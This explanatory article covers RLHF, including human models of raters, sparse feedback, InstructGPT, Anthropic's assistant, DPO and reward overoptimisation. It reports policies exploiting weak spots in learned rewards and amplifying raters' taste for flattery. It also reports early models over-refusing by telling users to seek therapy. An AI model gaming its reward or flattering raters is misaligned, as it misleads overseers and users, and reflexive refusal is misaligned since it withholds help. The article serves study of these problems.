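# Training assistants from human feedback, and what changes when feedback is sparse and the person is poorly understood

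## Feedback, goals and models of the human

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does, instead of on a score that an engineer writes beforehand. In the most common version, people compare two outputs and pick the one they prefer, and a neural network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices. The system then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and companies now use it to train chat assistants. It suits tasks that people can judge more easily than they can specify. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic, for which a suitable score is hard to write down.

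Training from human feedback needs many judgements and an assumption about how they relate to what people want. When an assistant works beside one person on one task, the assumption is less dependable and the judgements are scarcer, because the person spends most of the time acting rather than rating. One response is to give the assistant a human model, an explicit prediction of what the person will do given their goal and the situation, so that ordinary actions also count as evidence of that goal. How much this helps depends on how scarce the ratings are and how inaccurate the prediction is, which are quite different problems.

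### A helper and an unfinished shelf

Suppose someone is assembling either a tall bookcase or a low shoe rack, and the parts of both are mixed together on the floor. A household robot can fetch parts, hold a board in place, or wait. It can see the room clearly, but nobody has told it which unit the person is building.

In the standard vocabulary, the positions of the parts and the progress of the job make up the *state*, and fetching a board is an *action*. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent, human or machine, chooses its next action from what it has seen. A *reward function* is a numerical score for states or actions that stands for what the person wants: say, 1 for a finished unit, minus 0.01 for every move the robot makes, since a robot underfoot is a nuisance. The total over a run of $H$ steps is the *return*, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later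 rewards count for less:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h)$$

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is the search, through rewarded interaction with an environment, for a policy with a high expected return.

The robot doesn't know which unit is going up, so its problem is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. It is partially observable when a relevant fact is hidden, and the robot then has to act on a *belief*, a probability for each possible value of the hidden fact. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) uses this set-up for robots that help a human operator. The robot knows the state of the environment, is uncertain only about the user's goal, and infers that goal from the user's actions. *NOPA* (2023) does much the same for a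 home helper. The helper's expected reward is the probability, given everything the person has done so far, that the current state of the world satisfies the goal, minus a penalty for the helper's own action.

The robot infers the goal using Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts at 50:50 between the bookcase and the rack, and that at this stage people building the bookcase reach for a long side panel 80% of the time, while people building the rack do so 20% of the time. When the person picks up a long panel, the probability of the bookcase rises to 80%. A second long panel raises it to 94%, if the two picks are treated as independent. The robot now has good reason to fetch the bookcase's back board, even though nobody has rated anything.

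All of that evidence comes from the 80 and the 20, which together are a very small model of the human. If this person habitually clears long panels out of the way before starting on a shoe rack, the robot will grow confident about the wrong unit, and each further panel will make the error worse.

The goal need not be the only thing hidden from the assistant. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the assistant fully observes the task but cannot observe the person's beliefs or cognitive limits, such as limited memory. A builder who has forgotten where the screws are will walk to the wrong corner of the room, and the robot can learn nothing about the unit from that walk. The formal *assistance game*, in which person and assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at the start, generalises this picture. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues,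 2017), which scaled RLHF up to deep neural networks, describes its method as a special case of such a game in which the person can only state preferences.

### The human model that RLHF already has

To get from stated preferences to a reward function, RLHF needs some account of how the one produces the other. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of two outputs, the chance that a person prefers A is

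$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers the output with the higher reward depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. A *label* is one human judgement, usually a choice between two outputs. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula makes the recorded labels as probable as possible.

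The preference formula is already a simple model of the rater, who has a fixed score in mind for every output and makes random mistakes, less often as the gap between two scores widens. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people slip up at some constant rate however obvious the right choice is. Under the original formula, a 73% preference implies a gap of 1.0, but with the 10% of random answers included, it implies a gap of about 1.1. They also added up the reward over each short video clip without discounting, which, as they point out, amounts to modelling the rater as indifferent to when in the clip things happen.

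The Bradley-Terry model is one case of a broader assumption called *Boltzmann rationality*: people choose better options exponentially more often, with one parameter, $\beta$, for how reliable they are. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the chance of choosing option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ as

$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

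This expression leaves out a step that translates each option into robot behaviour. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person becomes almost certain to take the best option. With two options and $\beta=1$, the expression reduces to Bradley-Terry. Comparisons determine only the product of $\beta$ and the gap between the two options, so a careful rater who sees a small difference and a sloppy one who sees a large difference can produce identical labels.

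The general form is useful because the options don't have to be two outputs on a screen. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have demonstrated, and switching a robot off as a choice between the robot stopping now and carrying on. But the robot now has to guess the set of options, and if it is wrong about what else the person could have done, it draws the wrong conclusion about what they want.

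The same model describes a builder reaching for a side panel. In the shelf example, Boltzmann rationality gives the 80% figure when the long panel is worth about 1.4 more than the alternative to someone building a bookcase. But ordinary RLHF doesn't apply this model to the builder's actions. Its reward model predicts which of two finished outputs a rater will pick. It doesn't predict which part the builder will want next, or how they'll change their plan when a robot hands them an unexpected board.

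Even when raters judge behaviour after the fact, their preferences depend partly on what they believe the trained agent will be capable of, which the Bradley-Terry formula leaves out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines these beliefs. A rater may prefer the start of a path because it is the best start for an agent that makes no mistakes. If the trained agent does make mistakes, following that preference can end in disaster. In a study with human participants, priming people with different beliefs about the agent's abilities produced a statistically significant change in their preferences.

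### "Model-free", twice over

The term "model-free" has two meanings here, which people confuse. In reinforcement learning, it describes an algorithm. A model-based algorithm learns how the environment responds to actions and uses that knowledge to find a policy, while a model-free algorithm improves the policy directly by trial and error, without planning. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is widely used in RLHF, is model-free in this sense. The other meaning is that the system has no model of the person. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) explain how the two meanings become connected in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction). When a robot is around people, "how the world responds" includes what a person will do next and how the robot's own action changes that.

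A method can have one of these properties without the other. A team could train the shelf robot with PPO against a simulated builder. PPO does no planning, but a model of the human generates every scene the robot practises on, and any error in the simulation carries over into the policy. Another robot might plan ten moves ahead with an excellent physics model of boards and brackets, but treat the person as an inanimate object. To avoid confusion, "model-free RL algorithm" can mean one that does no planning, and "model-free preference learning" can mean learning from judgements without predicting how the person acts. RLHF for a chat assistant fits both descriptions when it uses PPO.

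How much to assume about the person is a matter of degree, and Swamy and colleagues compare three settings of the dial, in a simulated driving task:

- With *no prediction of the person*, the robot learns which of its own actions pay off. In the shelf case it might find out over many sessions that fetching screws early tends to go well.
- With a *learned predictor*, the robot fits a neural network to records of what people did (supervised imitation of this kind is called *behaviour cloning*) and plans its own actions around the forecasts.
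- With a *predictor that assumes a goal*, the robot takes it that the person is acting to increase some reward function, and learns only the unknown parts of that function. The authors call this a theory of mind.

Each step down the list leaves less to learn. A robot that assumes its builder wants one of two units only has to learn which, and one panel is strong evidence. A learned predictor needs data on enough people building enough shelves, and it has trouble with situations missing from that data. If nobody in the data had a robot passing them boards, the network's forecast of how people react to being passed one is unreliable, whereas a robot that assumes a goal can at least work out what a person who wants a bookcase would do with the board. That advantage lasts only as long as the assumption is roughly right. Swamy and colleagues say that no setting of the goal-based model's parameters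 will make it match how real people act. This mismatch between the assumed human model and people's real behavior is called *misspecification*.

### What makes feedback sparse

"Sparse" covers three different shortages, and a project can suffer from any of them without the others.

An assistant may get few labels from each person. In the 2017 experiments, contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips for each task, at 3 to 5 seconds a pair, which took about half an hour to five hours in total. That is little work for a laboratory training one reward function for everybody, but a person assembling a shelf won't make 700 comparisons to teach a robot how they personally like to work.

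Labels may arrive late. If the builder says "that was no help" after the robot has made forty moves, the robot has to spread one judgement over forty decisions, most of which may have been fine. The same difficulty arises in RL without human feedback, where, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, the reward may be zero until the end of a run. Jeon and colleagues suggest addressing this with feedback in which the person picks out the best stretch of the robot's behaviour. This takes more of the person's attention but helps identify which actions deserve credit.

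Labels may also cover only a small fraction of the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues report good results with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. This works because the reward model scores the rest, but it also means that the agent spends nearly all its training on scores no human has checked. The researchers found that they had to keep collecting comparisons as the agent changed, to stop it exploiting weak spots in the learned reward.

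A reward model would be more useful if it showed where it had few labels to learn from, but the standard kind returns a single score with no measure of uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists this among the standard model's basic faults. To approximate uncertainty, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on resampled data and sent the rater the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They call the approximation crude, and on some tasks it made performance worse.

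### Too few labels, or the wrong model of the rater

If a rater prefers answer A to answer B in 73% of comparisons, inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1.0, in A's favour.

With 20 independent comparisons, the usual 95% interval for the rater's true rate of preferring A runs from about 54% to 92%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1 to 2.5. (A formula designed for small samples gives about 0.0 to 1.9, so the choice of method matters with only 20 labels.) With 2,000 comparisons, the interval for the gap shrinks to about 0.9 to 1.1. Scarce feedback makes the estimate uncertain, and more labels fix that. A standard reward model fitted to either dataset would give the same point estimate of 1.0, without the interval.

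Now suppose that A has a flattering tone, which adds 1.5 to its reward for this rater, and that on reflection the rater would want flattery to count for nothing. The gap of 1.0 inferred from the labels is then the true gap plus 1.5, so the true gap is about -0.5 and B is the better answer. Without the flattery, the rater would choose A only 38% of the time.

More labels don't fix this. At 200,000 comparisons the interval runs from 0.98 to 1.00, but the true gap is still -0.5. Nobody can detect the problem from these labels alone, because a true gap of 1.0 with no bias and a true gap of -0.5 with a bias of 1.5 both predict a 73% preference for A. Telling the two cases apart requires something beyond these labels: comparisons in which both answers have the same tone, questions with checkable answers, or a better theory of how raters go wrong.

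Training then makes the error larger. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the learned reward as a mixture of real acceptability and a spurious feature that raters rewarded. RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the learned reward and a smaller $\lambda$ lets training move further from the starting policy. Suppose A and B start out equally likely and $\lambda$ is 0.2. If the learned reward is 1.0 higher for A than for B, the trained system is 148 times as likely to produce A. If the true reward is 0.5 higher for B, training on it would have made B about 12 times as likely as A. The paper also constructs a two-output example in which RLHF lowers the real acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive during training.

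Something close to this happened in an experiment by Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They used questions that lead people into known errors. In a classic example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda, and most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated raters who favoured the biased answer over the correct one three times out of four, equivalent to a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.1 in favour of the biased answer. Before this training, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time on the larger of their two question sets. After ordinary RLHF, with one fixed $\beta$ for every label, it did so less than 2% of the time, even though a quarter of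 the labels had favoured the correct answer.

To address this, Horter and colleagues trained a different human model on the same labels. A fixed $\beta$ treats every mistake as the same kind of noise. They instead had a second language model estimate, for each label, the probability that the chosen answer reflected a cognitive bias. The higher the estimate, the lower they set $\beta$ for that label, which gave suspect judgements less weight. Accuracy rose to 67.6%.

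This is good evidence that the human model was the bottleneck in that experiment, but weaker evidence that the fix would work on real raters, since the biased labels were synthetic and the questions had known answers. The fix also depends on the judging model detecting the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the correct-answer rate ended over 80 percentage points above ordinary RLHF; for the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Someone also has to decide which preferences count as mistakes. The paper acknowledges the risk of paternalism and confines the method to biases with long experimental records, which might exclude a taste for flattery.

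A slightly wrong model of a person can lead to a large error in the reward inferred from their actions. One result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) is that, for any dataset of continuous actions and any assumed model, it is possible to construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the inferred reward has a squared error more than half of the largest that the space of possible rewards allows. The construction is contrived, since the person's behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data.

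The hopeful result rules such people out by assuming that choices respond smoothly to rewards (technically, that the policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters). Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never tips them over to vanilla. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

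The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real policy $\pi^*$ is from the assumed one $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person encounters, and $c$ is larger the more strongly the assumption holds. When it holds, a more accurate human model lowers the upper bound on the reward error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails. But in their tests on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and with real human players, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

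That is reassuring only about small errors. In the flattery example, the error in the gap is exactly the size of the omitted bias, yet the wrong answer still ranks first. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one of their grid worlds, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond the few steps they look ahead. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as good. When the observer knew the kind of irrationality, it sometimes made the person's goals easier to infer.

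## Chat assistants trained on human comparisons

Chat assistants are the best-known success of RLHF, and the early ones used only the Bradley-Terry formula to model the people giving feedback. They had two advantages over a shelf-building robot. The underlying language model could already do much of what people asked, and one reward model could learn from many people's judgements.

In the 2017 experiments with robots and games, Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once: the agent practised and adjusted its policy to raise its predicted reward, a person compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the network that predicted the reward was repeatedly refitted to all the comparisons so far. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. On some tasks the agent did better with human feedback than with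 the task's real reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way. Other researchers then applied the method to summarising text, and in 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a recipe for a general assistant. Both recipes are now outdated, and the models are weak by present standards, but the newer methods below are easiest to understand as changes to one part of these recipes.

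### The InstructGPT pipeline

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is a different skill from following instructions. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it replied with three more writing assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the researchers turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the requested story.

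The researchers started with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which means training a model further to imitate examples of the wanted behaviour. Labellers wrote example replies, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them.

Next came the comparisons. Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs: 6 pairs for four replies, 36 for nine. The reward model was a smaller GPT-3, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), whose last layer the researchers had replaced so that it output a single score. Training minimised this loss:

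$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the reply that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other reply, $r_\theta$ the reward model's score and $\sigma$ the logistic function, so $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of the labeller's choice. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred reply 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred reply 2 points below. The fraction in front gives each prompt the same weight, however many replies the labeller ranked.

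Ranking nine replies produces 36 pairs, but these provide much less information than 36 separate judgements because each reply appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt in the same batch.

In the last stage, the SFT model received a customer's prompt, wrote one reply and got one score. PPO adjusted it to maximise

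$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\left[\log\pi_\phi(x)\right]$$

The first term is the reward model's score for the reply.

The second is a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The logarithm is positive when the new policy $\pi_\phi$ makes a reply more likely than the SFT model did. Its average over the policy's own replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the SFT model. The penalty is included because the reward model was trained only on replies of a certain kind, and its scores for very different replies may be meaningless. With $\lambda=0.02$, the value OpenAI used, a reply that the policy makes 100 times as likely as the SFT model did loses 0.09 points.

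This penalty only weakly restrains the policy. Here $\lambda$ is a tenth of its value in the flattery example, so a score gap of 0.1 has the same effect as a gap of 1.0 did there. Raters would split about 52.5 to 47.5 between two replies whose scores differ by 0.1, but if both start out equally likely, the policy that maximises the first two terms produces the better-scored one 148 times as often. Training pushes the policy in this direction, though it stopped after 256,000 replies and may not have got that far.

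The third term rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text well. Without it, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. A stronger KL penalty did not fully reverse these losses. Mixing in the original training data reversed more of them, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on some tests.

About 40 contractors supplied the labels. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, which included spotting sensitive content and agreeing with the researchers' own rankings. The training sets were small:

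| Stage | What labellers supplied for each prompt | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A model reply | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 replies | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 |

The 33,207 rankings come to somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers dropped ties.

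Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks that should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The 1.3-billion-parameter result concerns following instructions on the kinds of task that OpenAI's customers submitted, so it doesn't show that the smaller model contained as much knowledge as the larger one.

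Two labellers who compared the same replies agreed 72.6% of the time, and 77.3% of the time in a second group whose labels weren't used in training. If every pair were equally hard and labellers differed only by chance, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller picked the reply that most labellers preferred about 84% of the time. But the same figure could also come from careful labellers who want different things. Most comparisons had only one labeller, to limit costs, so the two explanations are hard to separate using the training data. The Bradley-Terry formula treats all disagreement as noise around one shared reward.

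InstructGPT picked up some of its labellers' habits. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because they had instructed labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

### Anthropic's assistant

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) skipped the demonstration stage. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose. They picked the better reply when collecting helpfulness data, but for harmlessness data they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply. The team collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons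 and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

These labels were noisier. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on a sample of 320 comparisons, where coin flips would give 50%. The crowdworkers also rarely checked facts, and they often preferred replies with links that didn't work. Still, the crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers advise treating that figure with caution.

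The harmlessness labels led many models trained earlier in the project to tell users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they showed the slightest displeasure. Crowdworkers had always picked the worse reply, and the conversation continued from it, so the reward model's thousands of harmlessness labels covered many bad replies but hardly any thoughtful answers to harmful requests. Refusing was easy to learn and scored well. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

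The same gap in coverage appears whenever training works. As the assistant improves, it produces kinds of replies for which the reward model has few labels, and the differences between them are harder to judge. Bai and colleagues' reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time among replies from the early models, but only 67% among replies from the later ones. They therefore retrained roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, crowdworkers talked to the newest assistant and chose between its replies, and the researchers used those choices to train a new reward model, which they then used to train the next assistant. To check that the benefit didn't come only from extra data, they trained two assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each, one using replies from the early model alone and the other using an even mix from early, middle and late models. Crowdworkers clearly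 preferred the assistant trained on the mixed data, which suggests that the choice of replies to compare matters as well as the number of comparisons.

### Dropping the reward model

The pipeline needs several large networks at once, and the reinforcement learning stage can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to go straight from the comparisons to the policy. The method, DPO, starts from the same goal of a high reward with a KL penalty. The optimal policy for that goal has a known form:

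$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, usually the SFT model, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is hard to use directly, because computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible reply. But it can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

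$Z(x)$ is the same for any two replies to the same prompt, so it cancels out of the reward gap, which is all that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. What remains is a loss with no separate reward model in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right],\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\lambda\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

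This loss is the same as the reward model's, except that a reply's score, $s_\theta$, now measures how much more likely the policy has made it since training began. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the policy has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the other. The implied reward gap is $0.1\times\ln 4$, or 0.14, which corresponds to a 53.5% chance that a labeller chooses the preferred reply. If labellers choose it more often than that, training keeps pushing the two scores apart. It pushes hardest on pairs whose scores are in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

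"Direct Preference Optimization" reports results at least as good as PPO's on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO also takes less compute, since the model doesn't have to generate replies during training. But its derivation still assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, so any preference for flattery in their labels passes into the policy just as it would through a reward model.

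### Why a modest number of labels was enough

Training the largest InstructGPT by reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. Over 96% of the InstructGPT training data was English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. Some tens of thousands of prompts and less than 2% of GPT-3's computing probably didn't teach it French or programming. It already had these abilities, and the labels taught it when to use them. Bai and colleagues also suggest that this training may mostly focus the model on a subset of what it could do before. A robot that has never handled a shelf panel can't rely on already having the skills it needs.

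Pooling labels from different people also helps a great deal. One person's labels are useful for another as long as the two mostly want the same thing, and most people want their questions answered clearly. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by splitting their labellers into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out almost as accurately (69.6%) as those of the groups they were trained on (72.4%).

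That result covers a narrow range of strangers. All the labellers came from the same two vendors and worked under one company's instructions. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35. At Anthropic, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data when the team first checked. Pooling also works only for questions on which people agree. It can't show which of two reasonable styles a particular user likes, and few users will supply thousands of labels to settle that.

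In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, each episode consists of one prompt and one reply. A labeller can therefore choose between two replies without knowing what would happen later, and the whole score applies to a single reply. Training does not require predicting what the person will do next, because the episode ends with the reply.

### Too much of a learned reward

The KL penalty guards against *reward overoptimisation*, in which a policy's score on the reward model can keep rising while its replies get worse. Measuring this with people is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then optimised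 against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

The gold score rose and then fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the gain in gold score fitted

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it fitted

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

with different values of $a$ and $b$ in each case. The first curve peaks at $d=a/2b$, and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The second peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and is back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed its predictions at $n=60{,}000$, which is a fairly demanding test for a fitted curve.

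The gold model always marked the reply with the higher gold score as the better one, so careless or biased raters cannot explain the fall in gold score. It fell because the proxies had too few labels, or were too small, to copy the gold model everywhere. More labels gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues show that normally distributed errors in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but would never make it fall. Either the errors were not normally distributed, or the policy was finding replies on which the proxy was badly wrong. With real raters, any bias in their judgements would add to these errors.

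They also found a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size did hardly better than chance, and going over the same data four times did not help. (An internal result at OpenAI contradicted the finding that larger models need just as many comparisons, so the exact figure may be particular to their set-up.) A company can easily collect 2,000 labels, but that is a great many for one person who wants an assistant to learn their tastes from scratch.

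The KL penalty was a weaker safeguard than its place in the objective suggests. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it acted like stopping training early, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Bai and colleagues used a penalty weight of only 0.001 and thought the term might be unnecessary. They checked for overoptimisation by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. A policy trained against one of these models scored equally well on both for about 150,000 training samples. From then on, it scored higher on the model it was trained against.

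DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and its relatives, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in $d$ does about as well. Part of the cause is that models learn simple features such as length, especially small models and those with a tight KL budget. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

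How far a policy can safely move should depend on how many labels lie behind the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out that relation. In their model, every possible reply has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the labels help to pick a good one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain over the starting policy is at most

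$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the data, sets the limit. A budget well below the logarithm wastes labels, and one well above it invites overoptimisation.

Because of the logarithm, extra labels raise the ceiling very little. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. To test the form of the law, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, but the test used no human labels. The theory also leaves out generalisation. It treats the qualities of replies as independent, so a label on one reply carries no information about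 a reply that nobody has compared. Real reward models are useful because they generalise, and a good model of a person would be useful for the same reason.

### Feedback from models, principles and tests

Language models can replace human raters in training as well as in experiments. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers took an assistant trained on human labels for helpfulness alone and trained it to be harmless using feedback from a language model guided by written principles. For comparison, they also trained assistants on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Rafailov and colleagues describe the human contribution in this line of work as only a text rubric for the model that does the labelling.

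This makes labels cheap and relieves the shortage of them, but the model of the person can still be wrong, because the judge is itself a model of what people would prefer. A crowdworker's unstated habits matter less, while the wording of the principles and the way the judging model applies them matter more. If the judge favors long answers, that bias will run consistently through all its labels, even if there are a million of them. Written principles have one advantage over Anthropic's red-team data, which is that they can describe a good answer to a harmful request even if nobody has yet seen a model give one.

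For some tasks, a program can compute the reward without anyone judging preferences, by running code against a set of tests or comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Flattery doesn't increase this kind of reward, although a policy can still exploit a badly written test. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. That suggests using tests where answers can be checked, written principles where someone can state what is wanted, and human feedback for the rest.

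### What a single reply leaves out

All of these methods can still judge one reply at a time, but the value of some replies depends on what comes after them. Suppose someone asks for a cover letter without naming the job, and two kinds of job are equally likely. If a useful letter is worth 1, an assistant that guesses will average 0.5. An assistant that first asks which job it is might annoy the user slightly, which subtracts 0.1, but then succeed 95% of the time, for an average of 0.85. A labeller who sees only the next reply compares a finished letter with a question, and may prefer the letter.

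*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rater can hardly judge a request for more detail without seeing the user's answer and what the assistant does with it. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT listed asking for clarification as helpful when a request was too confusing, but labellers still had to imagine the benefit. OpenAI had also told them to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, which would remove some of the cases where a question helps most.

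Lang and colleagues tested the alternative, in which each label compares two whole conversations. In their task, a teacher tries to teach a topic without knowing whether the student prefers lectures, discussion or hands-on work. As with the bookcase and the shoe rack, the assistant can discover the hidden fact by paying attention. Small language models played both parts, and Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences, following a description of good teaching. For the single-turn version, Gemini Ultra compared two possible next remarks by the teacher and estimated their effect on the whole conversation.

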